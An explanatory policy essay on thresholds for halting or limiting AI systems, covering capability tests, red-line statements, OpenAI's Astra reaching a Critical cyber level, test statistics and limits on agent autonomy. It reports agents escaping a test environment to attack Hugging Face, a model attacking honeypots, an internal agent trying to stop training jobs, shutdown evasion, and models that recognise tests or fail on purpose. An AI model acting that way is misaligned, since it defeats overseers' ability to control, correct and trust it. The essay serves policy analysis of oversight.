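Testers can't let anyone make a biological or chemical weapon to see whether a model helps. They can instead ask the model technical questions, have experts grade its advice, or run a trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory work, some with the model and some with only the internet. A trial gives the best evidence but is slow and expensive. Suppose 5% of volunteers would succeed with only the internet and 15% would succeed with the model. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual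 5% significance level. With ten people in each group, they would expect one or two successes with the model and one or none without it, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

The risk also depends on whom the model is helping. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. A model could cross CB-1 by explaining published methods to someone with little training. To cross CB-2, it would have to contribute something that a capable team could not easily work out alone. A model below CB-2 may therefore still be dangerous when an amateur uses it, and a trial with untrained volunteers cannot show whether a model has crossed CB-2.

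Self-replication means that an agent copies its own weights to another computer and gets the copy running without permission. Any agent that can run commands can easily copy a file, but reaching the weights, obtaining enough computing power and keeping the copy running are hard. If the agent manages each of these three steps 40% of the time, it replicates in about 6% of attempts. This rate depends heavily on how well the developer guards the weights, so the same model could exceed the threshold at one company but not at another with better security.

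A great many ordinary coding agents would meet a threshold based only on the ability to evade shutdown, because an agent with permission to edit files on its own computer can often delete the program that would switch it off. Officials need to know whether the agent would do this without being asked. To measure that inclination, testers can give the agent a long task, announce a shutdown before it has finished, and count how often it interferes with the shutdown.

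### Three public statements on where to draw the line

Scientists and campaigners have proposed forbidding some of these capabilities outright. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

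- be able to make copies of itself, or build better versions, unless people expressly approve and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
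- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The Beijing list's line on power concerns what a system does, while its lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do. A model that could hack a bank but refuses has therefore still crossed the line on cyberattacks. The list also sets no numerical thresholds, so a regulator would have to decide how much help is "substantial" and how large a loss is "serious".

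The *Consensus Statement* puts the burden of proof on developers, who should convincingly demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. A later statement from the same group, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would have them demonstrate this to their own country's authorities. Such a rule keeps a model off the market when the evidence is inconclusive, whereas the July FRONTIER Act allows its release, because an official has to find an imminent catastrophic risk to block it.

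The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has much wider backing, with more than 300 prominent signatories, but is less specific. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers give examples, such as a ban on giving AI systems nuclear launch authority, but endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One of the organisations involved later collected seven candidate areas for red lines at a meeting in Athens. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists them, including loss of control, cyberattack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and notes that participants did not fully agree on the specific red lines proposed there.

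The vagueness probably helped the Global Call attract signatures. It is easier to agree that there should be a limit on cyberattack capabilities than to agree on which models exceed it, and a government could sign without knowing whether it would have to halt anything.

A third statement, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a prohibition on developing a whole class of system, superintelligence, instead of listing abilities. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Beijing list has no such condition for restarting. Stuart Russell, who signed, said the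 proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Requiring public support makes more sense if the decision to build such systems belongs to the public whatever the experts conclude, which is part of what the signatories were claiming. It would be an odd condition for a safety rule, since support could disappear while the evidence improved.

### How GPT-6 Astra crossed OpenAI's line

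OpenAI has set its own thresholds since December 2023 in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The policy defines its High and Critical levels in cybersecurity by what a model can do, without specifying a score. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

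On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then still in development. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because known flaws may appear in a model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's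 sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are strong evidence of what Astra can do, because a working attack is hard to explain away. A perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published examples come from browsers and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge how far they generalised. Given the same results, a developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have waited for more evidence.

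OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after the finding, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported. Only a small group of testers could at first use its advanced cybersecurity abilities, and the company planned to extend access to more people doing defensive work. Other users got a version with stronger refusals and filters, plus monitors that check its reasoning and actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security.

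Astra probably crossed a red line as worded in the Beijing statement, because a model that can break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step could very likely cause serious financial losses. OpenAI could reply that the public version is not "able" to do so because its safeguards prevent it. The statement does not specify whether ability means what the weights can do or what the finished product will do, and whether Astra counts as a violation or a success depends on which is meant.

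### Whether a threshold answered by safeguards is a stop

OpenAI did halt some activity because Astra was approaching the Critical level. Besides the internal work it paused in August, it suspended certain training runs for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back a large reinforcement learning run until August 28. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act were therefore too harsh in early September when they claimed, in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that the leading companies had taken no "meaningful steps" to honour their promises to halt. But when OpenAI announced that Astra was at the Critical level, it also said that the safeguards were good enough for release.

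In effect, OpenAI's rule is to hold a model back if its capability is Critical and its safeguards are insufficient, which can amount to a real halt. Defenders need models that find flaws, and OpenAI was reporting Astra's two zero-days to the software's maintainers. A rule that halted every model with that capability would have kept those flaws hidden from the maintainers, though perhaps from attackers as well.

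Such a rule also needs a test of the safeguards, which is more open to dispute. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one in a series of ten would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the filters would also have to miss the request, so the chance of actual harm is lower. Still, a 91.5% refusal rate alone would not reassure many people, and the case for release depends heavily on the other safeguards.

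As in the invented break-in rule, safeguards on the public version also do nothing about stolen weights or unfiltered use inside the company. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards must cover internal development as well as release, which is more than a rule limited to public products would require.

*Path to Astra* gives no refusal rate below which OpenAI would have withheld the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold could have stopped Astra for long or only required the company to add protections until it was satisfied. OpenAI also defined the level, judged the evidence, designed the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient itself. A legislature could keep the same two-part rule but set a minimum result for the safeguards and have CAISI test them. A developer that failed would then have to stop, while others would only be delayed.

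### What a run without a success proves

Whoever does the testing, a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance that it never succeeds in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

By this standard, an agent that fails all 10 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. Doubling the number of runs roughly halves this upper bound.

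| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

A single success among the 299 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would need 473 runs in total to get it below 1% again.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high. At that rate, an attacker who can run an agent 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To hold that chance to 1%, the success rate has to be about 0.01%, and showing this takes nearly 30,000 runs without a success. That many runs is affordable for an automated hacking test that costs a few dollars a run. It is not feasible for laboratory trials with volunteers, which test for biological weapons capabilities, where a single success could do the most damage.

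The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and often they are not. Nguyen and Fithian found that agents tend to pass or fail the same task every time, so 299 attempts at one break-in may reveal little more than the first few. Testers learn more from 299 different break-ins, if these resemble the ones an attacker would try. Testers also have to use a scaffold as good as the attacker's.

Under a stop rule, who bears the burden of proof could decide more cases than which test is used. If a regulator must show that a model is dangerous, one convincing example of the model succeeding at a dangerous task may be enough. The Beijing statement instead proposes that developers show their models are safe, which they may never finish doing, at least for harms where even one success in 10,000 attempts is too many.

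### Models that recognise tests

This arithmetic also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Normally, 299 clean runs would put the rate below 1%. But if an agent recognises 90% of tests and holds back whenever it does, the same result would be consistent with a true rate of about 10%.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which it happened and added "honeypots", targets that an agent could reach only by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's training worked. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it had not just given up. But an agent that had learned to recognise honeypots would also score zero.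 Astra could have learned this, because OpenAI built the test in response to a famous incident and trained Astra with particular attention to staying within its authorised scope.

The evidence that models are recognising tests more often, including the OpenAI finding that Zvi reported, comes largely from the developers. It usually consists of remarks in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, such as that a situation looks artificial. Counting these remarks is a poor measure of recognition, because a model can recognise a test without writing so, or suspect one where there is none.

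When a model recognizes that it is being tested, tests of what it is inclined to do become less reliable than tests of what it can do. An agent can hide its hacking ability by failing a task on purpose, but testers can check for this by training it further with rewards for success and seeing whether its score jumps. No similar method works for shutdown tests, because training the model to interfere would create the behaviour the testers were looking for. A government could reasonably set a threshold on hacking ability and place some trust in a score below it, while treating a pass on a shutdown test as little evidence that the model would allow itself to be shut down.

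### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced on September 3 would make capability the trigger for a permanent ban. They introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions were in committee by early November. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

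The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The sponsors' September 23 release, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

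The September 3 wording might already have covered the best existing models. They can translate, write programs, summarise contracts and solve mathematical problems at least as well as an average adult, and that is arguably a broad range of tasks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as capable as people in general. A prosecutor would have quoted his remark, although it was not a measurement and he had a product to sell.

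The later wording is narrower but doesn't specify which humans a system has to exceed. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 90 of 100 cognitive tasks, the average professional in the relevant field at 60, and the best person in the world at 20. It would be superintelligent compared with either average but not with the best person. The Future of Life Institute's definition avoids this ambiguity by requiring a system to outperform all humans, and a bill that used that wording would probably cover no current general-purpose model.

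Counting domains is just as open to dispute. A model that wins in 6 of 10 domains exceeds people in most of them, but if a regulator splits one of the other 4 into three, the score is 6 of 12 and the ban no longer applies. The regulator would have to publish the list of domains in advance, and developers would lobby over it. Current models also have odd gaps. METR found, for example, that none of the evaluations the models designed was useful. A ban that depends on an average across domains could allow a model far beyond people at hacking but mediocre at everything else.

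The disempowerment part of the definition would catch that model if anyone could test for it. Nobody can stage the event as a test, and a simulation would have to include the police, armies and engineers who would respond. A regulator could break the plan into steps and test them separately. If there were five steps and an agent managed each half the time, a single attempt would succeed about 3% of the time. A hundred independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but the first failure would presumably put people on guard. Whether an agent poses this threat also depends as much on the world as on the model. An agent that poses no such threat today might do so once it runs the payment system, without any change to its weights.

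An older Senate proposal, S. 2938 of 2025, defines superintelligence in a way that is easier to apply, though for a testing programme rather than a ban. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines it as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. Each condition narrows the definition and gives testers something more concrete to look for.

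The Sanders and Casar bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. These characteristics are much closer to what a laboratory can test, but read broadly, they cover far more than superintelligence. Any model that can bluff at poker can deceive a human, and an agent that rewrites its own stored instructions has in some sense modified its functions. The Beijing statement is narrower, because it forbids only consistent deception of designers or regulators about the other red lines. A court might read a similar limit into the bill, but a developer whose staff risked prison would not want to rely on that.

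The part of the bill most likely to halt anything soon depends on training compute, not capability. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the EU AI Act uses a compute threshold to halt work. A developer could do nothing to end the pause, because that would depend on the government's hiring and rule-making. According to The Standard, companies also could not modify or fine-tune covered systems in the meantime. Read literally, this would prevent a developer from retraining a model already in public use to refuse a newly discovered kind of attack.

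## Thresholds on what an agent may do without a person

A halt based on capability stops every use of a model, including harmless ones. A government could instead keep the model available and limit what an agent may do without a person's approval. The limit might apply to the number of actions, the length of a run, the agent's permissions or the number of copies running at once.

An agent that reaches such a limit only has to wait for an answer, so a badly placed limit does little harm. If a check takes $1 of somebody's time and could prevent a $2,000 mistake, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.05%. This assumes the person checking would notice the mistake.

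### Counting actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row. Osogami, an IBM researcher, shares Cohen and colleagues' worry about long-term planning agents. He argues that designers can remove obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from those an agent may take, and that the remaining danger lies in long combinations of individually harmless actions. In its simplest form, his rule allows an agent T consecutive actions once experience has shown that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, the agent needs a person's supervision to continue.

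He prefers this to a compute threshold because training compute leaves out the reasoning an agent does while it works, and inference compute is hard to count. An agent can reuse the stored results of earlier reasoning, or learn from them and later solve the same problem with little computation. Actions are easier to observe because software can record them. Earlier research on safe agents used the state of the world to judge whether an action was safe, but nobody can observe everything that might matter to an agent working on the open internet.

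Under one version of the proposal, a developer or deployer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, a limit on consecutive actions and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment.

Raising the limit from T − 1 to T actions resembles the paradox of the heap, except that each increase needs new evidence. At one extra action a week, going from 100 to 1,000 would take more than 17 years. Doubling the limit each time would take only four increases, but a clean record at 500 actions is much weaker evidence about 1,000 than about 501. Osogami also warns that an agent might behave well until a chosen date, and a clean record before then, however long, would not reveal such an agent.

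The proposal leaves open which actions to count. Osogami suggests counting those that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and ignoring individual tokens. But an agent can write a script that sends 10,000 emails and run it with one command. If the regulator counts commands, the agent has taken one action, and a developer that chooses its own measure has a reason to count commands.

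Splitting a task among agents causes a similar problem. An agent that starts 20 helpers, each allowed 100 actions, can have them take 2,000 actions without consulting anyone. Osogami would therefore count all the actions of agents working together, which he calls an action graph. A central controller could keep this count, and separate agents could report their actions to one another. He has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

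He also leaves open how to make an agent stop reliably at its limit. He suggests, as one option, building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down. A counter in the harness seems safer, since it does not depend on training having worked.

### Levels of autonomy

Another way to set the limit is by the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five such roles.

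| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, faces a high risk or needs approval |
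| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read the logs or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. It cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such scales can support regulation.

A legislature could go further and forbid level 5. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, support a similar limit. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that risks to people increase as users hand over more control, and that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

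One objection is that the definition depends on how tight the constraints are, since an agent confined to one folder and an agent told only to obey the law both have predefined constraints. People also disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that none is in operation, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives two research systems as examples of level 5, including Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft.

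Autonomy is also a poor guide to danger when the tasks differ. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate nearly a million actions by agents on scales from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These ratings are rough estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but they suggest that a ban on level 5 would stop many harmless agents and miss some dangerous ones. They do not refute Mitchell and colleagues, whose claim is about giving more control to an agent.

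A further objection is that human control may be worth less than Mitchell and colleagues assume, and there is now some evidence on this.

### What people do when an agent asks for approval

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stretch of work was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. A one-hour limit would therefore have affected fewer than one stretch in a thousand, though agents now often run for hours.

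The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic thinks users had also come to trust the agent and give it harder work. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because their tasks are harder.

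When customers built their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which are the hardest to check.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

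Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so 110 would have passed both. If the $1 check catches mistakes at the testers' rate, it is worth using against a possible $2,000 mistake only when the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.4%, roughly seven times the earlier figure.

Anthropic argued in the February study against a law that would require approval for every action. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run longer. The testers were not protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, such a law would probably make people click through many approvals without adding much safety.

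People review an agent's work better when they are asked fewer, more meaningful questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, a person who spends 30 seconds on each needs more than eight hours to review them all. If about 8 are irreversible, the person could spend ten minutes on each of those and finish in 80 minutes.

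### Official rules on human approval

Existing rules mostly do not require a person to approve every action an AI system takes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. This requirement was to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 14 applies based on what a system is for, not how long it runs without a person, so an agent that orders office supplies would probably fall outside it at any level of autonomy.

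The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), asks organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an agent edits sensitive data, makes payments, sends messages or permanently deletes files. Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, can also trigger a check. Permissions should generally expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and an agent should not have more authority than the person it acts for.

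IMDA also wants organisations to check whether human reviewers are still effective, for example by tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves 300 requests in a row at two seconds each is probably not reading them. The framework is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

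In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos lets an agent handle about 60% of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent finds the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

China's May 2026 policy on agents separates decisions that only people may make, those that need a user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say, and developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. It is unclear how a user can keep the final say once an agent has bought a non-refundable ticket. By September, China had begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard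 for agents, which could settle such questions.

In November, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 17 other organisations issued a self-discipline convention. Caijing's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) describes it as carrying out part of the May policy. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that it calls for automatic cut-offs when agents behave abnormally, and for users to keep final control over important matters. Two days later, China News Service's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reported that the industry ministry would tighten its management of network access for devices with agents. Phones already need a network-access licence in China, so this may be a more direct way to hold back a product than the convention.

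### An agent that handles a firm's purchases

Suppose a furniture maker lets an agent buy its materials. The firm's payment and account software, which the agent cannot change, applies four limits:

- A person must approve any purchase above $2,000.
- All copies of the agent together may spend at most $10,000 a day.
- The agent's permissions expire at 5 p.m. each working day, and a person renews them the next working morning.
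- A person must approve any contract, any new supplier and any change to a supplier's bank details.

On Monday, the agent buys $300 of sandpaper and $1,800 of varnish without asking anyone. It then misreads the stock records, concludes that the firm is almost out of hinges, and starts placing orders of $1,900 each, which are too small to need approval. After four of them the day's total is $9,700, and the software blocks the fifth. A person investigates and finds that the firm has ordered up to $7,600 of hinges it does not need. Without the daily limit, an agent placing one such order every ten minutes could have spent about $91,000 in eight hours. If three copies had each had their own $10,000 allowance, the firm could have lost up to $30,000.

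On Tuesday, a supplier offers a discount for a two-year contract at $1,500 a month. The first payment is within both spending limits, but the contract commits the firm to $36,000. The rule on contracts stops the agent from signing. The limit on duration matters most at the end of the week, because if the agent repeats the hinge mistake on Friday, it cannot spend another $20,000 over the weekend while nobody is watching.

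The following week, an email that appears to come from the varnish supplier gives new bank details. Changing the details costs nothing, and the next $1,800 payment would be within the limits. The firm avoids the fraud only if the person who has to approve the change calls the supplier instead of clicking "yes".

Unlike capability tests, spending limits let the firm calculate its largest possible daily loss through these payments without knowing how capable the agent is or why it might go wrong. But the calculation covers only money that passes through the payment software. A spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the firm's customer list to a stranger, so the firm would also need a limit on outgoing messages.

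These figures would work poorly as law, because a $2,000 limit might be far too high for a market stall and would be far too low for an airline buying fuel. A legislature could instead require each company to set its own limits and enforce them with software outside the model, and let regulators check that the limits exist and work. It could reserve fixed rules for a few actions that are dangerous at any company, such as switching off part of a power grid.

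### Whether to regulate use and leave capability alone

The purchasing example supports a broader view that governments should regulate only how people use AI and never halt a model because of what it can do. Harm comes from actions, and a limit on use can stop an attack while still letting defenders look for software flaws. Anthropic's data also support this view, because users gave the same agent very different amounts of freedom, which no test before release could have measured.

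However, a limit on use works only if whoever runs the agent is willing to follow it. A criminal who uses an agent to break into computers will not have a colleague approve each attempt. A company that offers a model over the internet can refuse service, but once it has published the weights, anyone can run the model with a harness that has no counter and no approval step. Osogami accepts that malicious users could get around his limits, and he would rely on legal penalties, which should deter companies more than anonymous hackers. China's policy faces the same difficulty because its developers increasingly publish their weights and cannot block a misbehaving agent on somebody else's computer.

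The limit also has to hold against the agent itself. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside a test environment, but they were capable enough to get past that limit and attack Hugging Face. Outlook India quotes a similar warning from Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. A regulator therefore needs to know whether an agent can get past its permissions before relying on them. That depends on the agent's capability, so a government cannot regulate use effectively while leaving capability alone altogether.

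For agents used inside an AI company, the developer usually writes the permissions, enforces them and decides whether to disclose failures. Anthropic reports that Claude, working internally, tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check blocked the commands. The incident is encouraging evidence that permissions can work on internal agents, but outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to publish it. A law governing AI use would have to cover internal deployment explicitly and give inspectors access to the logs.

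Enforcement is harder outside the company as well. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one continuous run. As a result, it often cannot tell whether a customer's agent has taken 10 actions or 10,000 since a person last looked. The customer would have to keep the count, so a regulator would need to supervise thousands of businesses, whereas a capability rule applies to a handful of developers.

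This burden is probably acceptable for a purchasing agent that can't break into the payment software, because the firm has good reason to enforce the limits and loses its own money if it sets them badly. But an agent that can break in could approve its own purchases.

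## Thresholds on AI that builds its successors

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which in turn build others. A flaw in an agent that helps build the next model can spread to every later one, unlike a purchasing agent's mistake that wastes a furniture maker's money. Several proposals treat recursive self-improvement as the point at which a government should slow or stop developers.

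### Why so many proposals choose this line

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He included automated research because it could accelerate the other three dangers.

Suppose officials expect that in 18 months a model will be able to run a month-long hacking campaign, and they need 12 months to write a rule and prepare the tests. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the model arrives in 9 months and the officials are 3 months late. A threshold on automated research might alert them before anyone has built the hacking model.

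Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian that developers' existing guardrails may no longer be enough once an AI system trains its own successor, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*. If each system built a smarter one, people might be unable to understand the latest model's reasoning or tell where the process was heading.

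Both arguments depend on how much automation speeds up progress. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities or whether it would pose severe risks. If waiting for experiments to finish takes up half of a project's time, an agent that did everything else instantly would only double the pace.

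### Code, leadership and task length

The simplest measure of automation is the share of a developer's code that AI writes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that this share is more than 80% at Anthropic. It is a poor measure of how much research is automated, because a person may still have decided what the code should do and which experiments to run. It also has little room left to rise, so progress could become several times faster while the share went from 80% to 95%. A company that makes accounting software could also reach 80% without doing any AI research.

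Another measure is the share of research that AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so changing the rating model could change the share even if the research stayed the same. A statute would also have to specify how to weight tasks. If AI leads 26 tasks that would take a person an hour each, and people lead 74 that take 40 hours each, AI leads 26% of the tasks but less than 1% of the work.

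The length of research task a model can complete depends less on how a company organises its staff, and outside evaluators could test it before the company started using the model. However, METR's automatically scored tasks leave out much of research, such as deciding what is worth trying. A test of what a model can do also doesn't measure how much a company uses it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would make a model's abilities a trigger for reporting. As Fist and colleagues quote it, it covers an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A regulator would have to decide how much acceleration is material.

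### Whether the pace of progress has doubled

A government could also measure the pace of AI progress and act once it had stayed at double its earlier rate for a sustained period. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

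METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3. The multiple was 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A regulator with a threshold of 2 could not tell from these results whether Anthropic had crossed it.

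The choice of method matters as much as the statistical error. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

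The cause of the acceleration is uncertain too. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, so a rule that required AI to have doubled the pace would not yet apply.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not fully carry over to the whole company. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the company works only about twice as fast.

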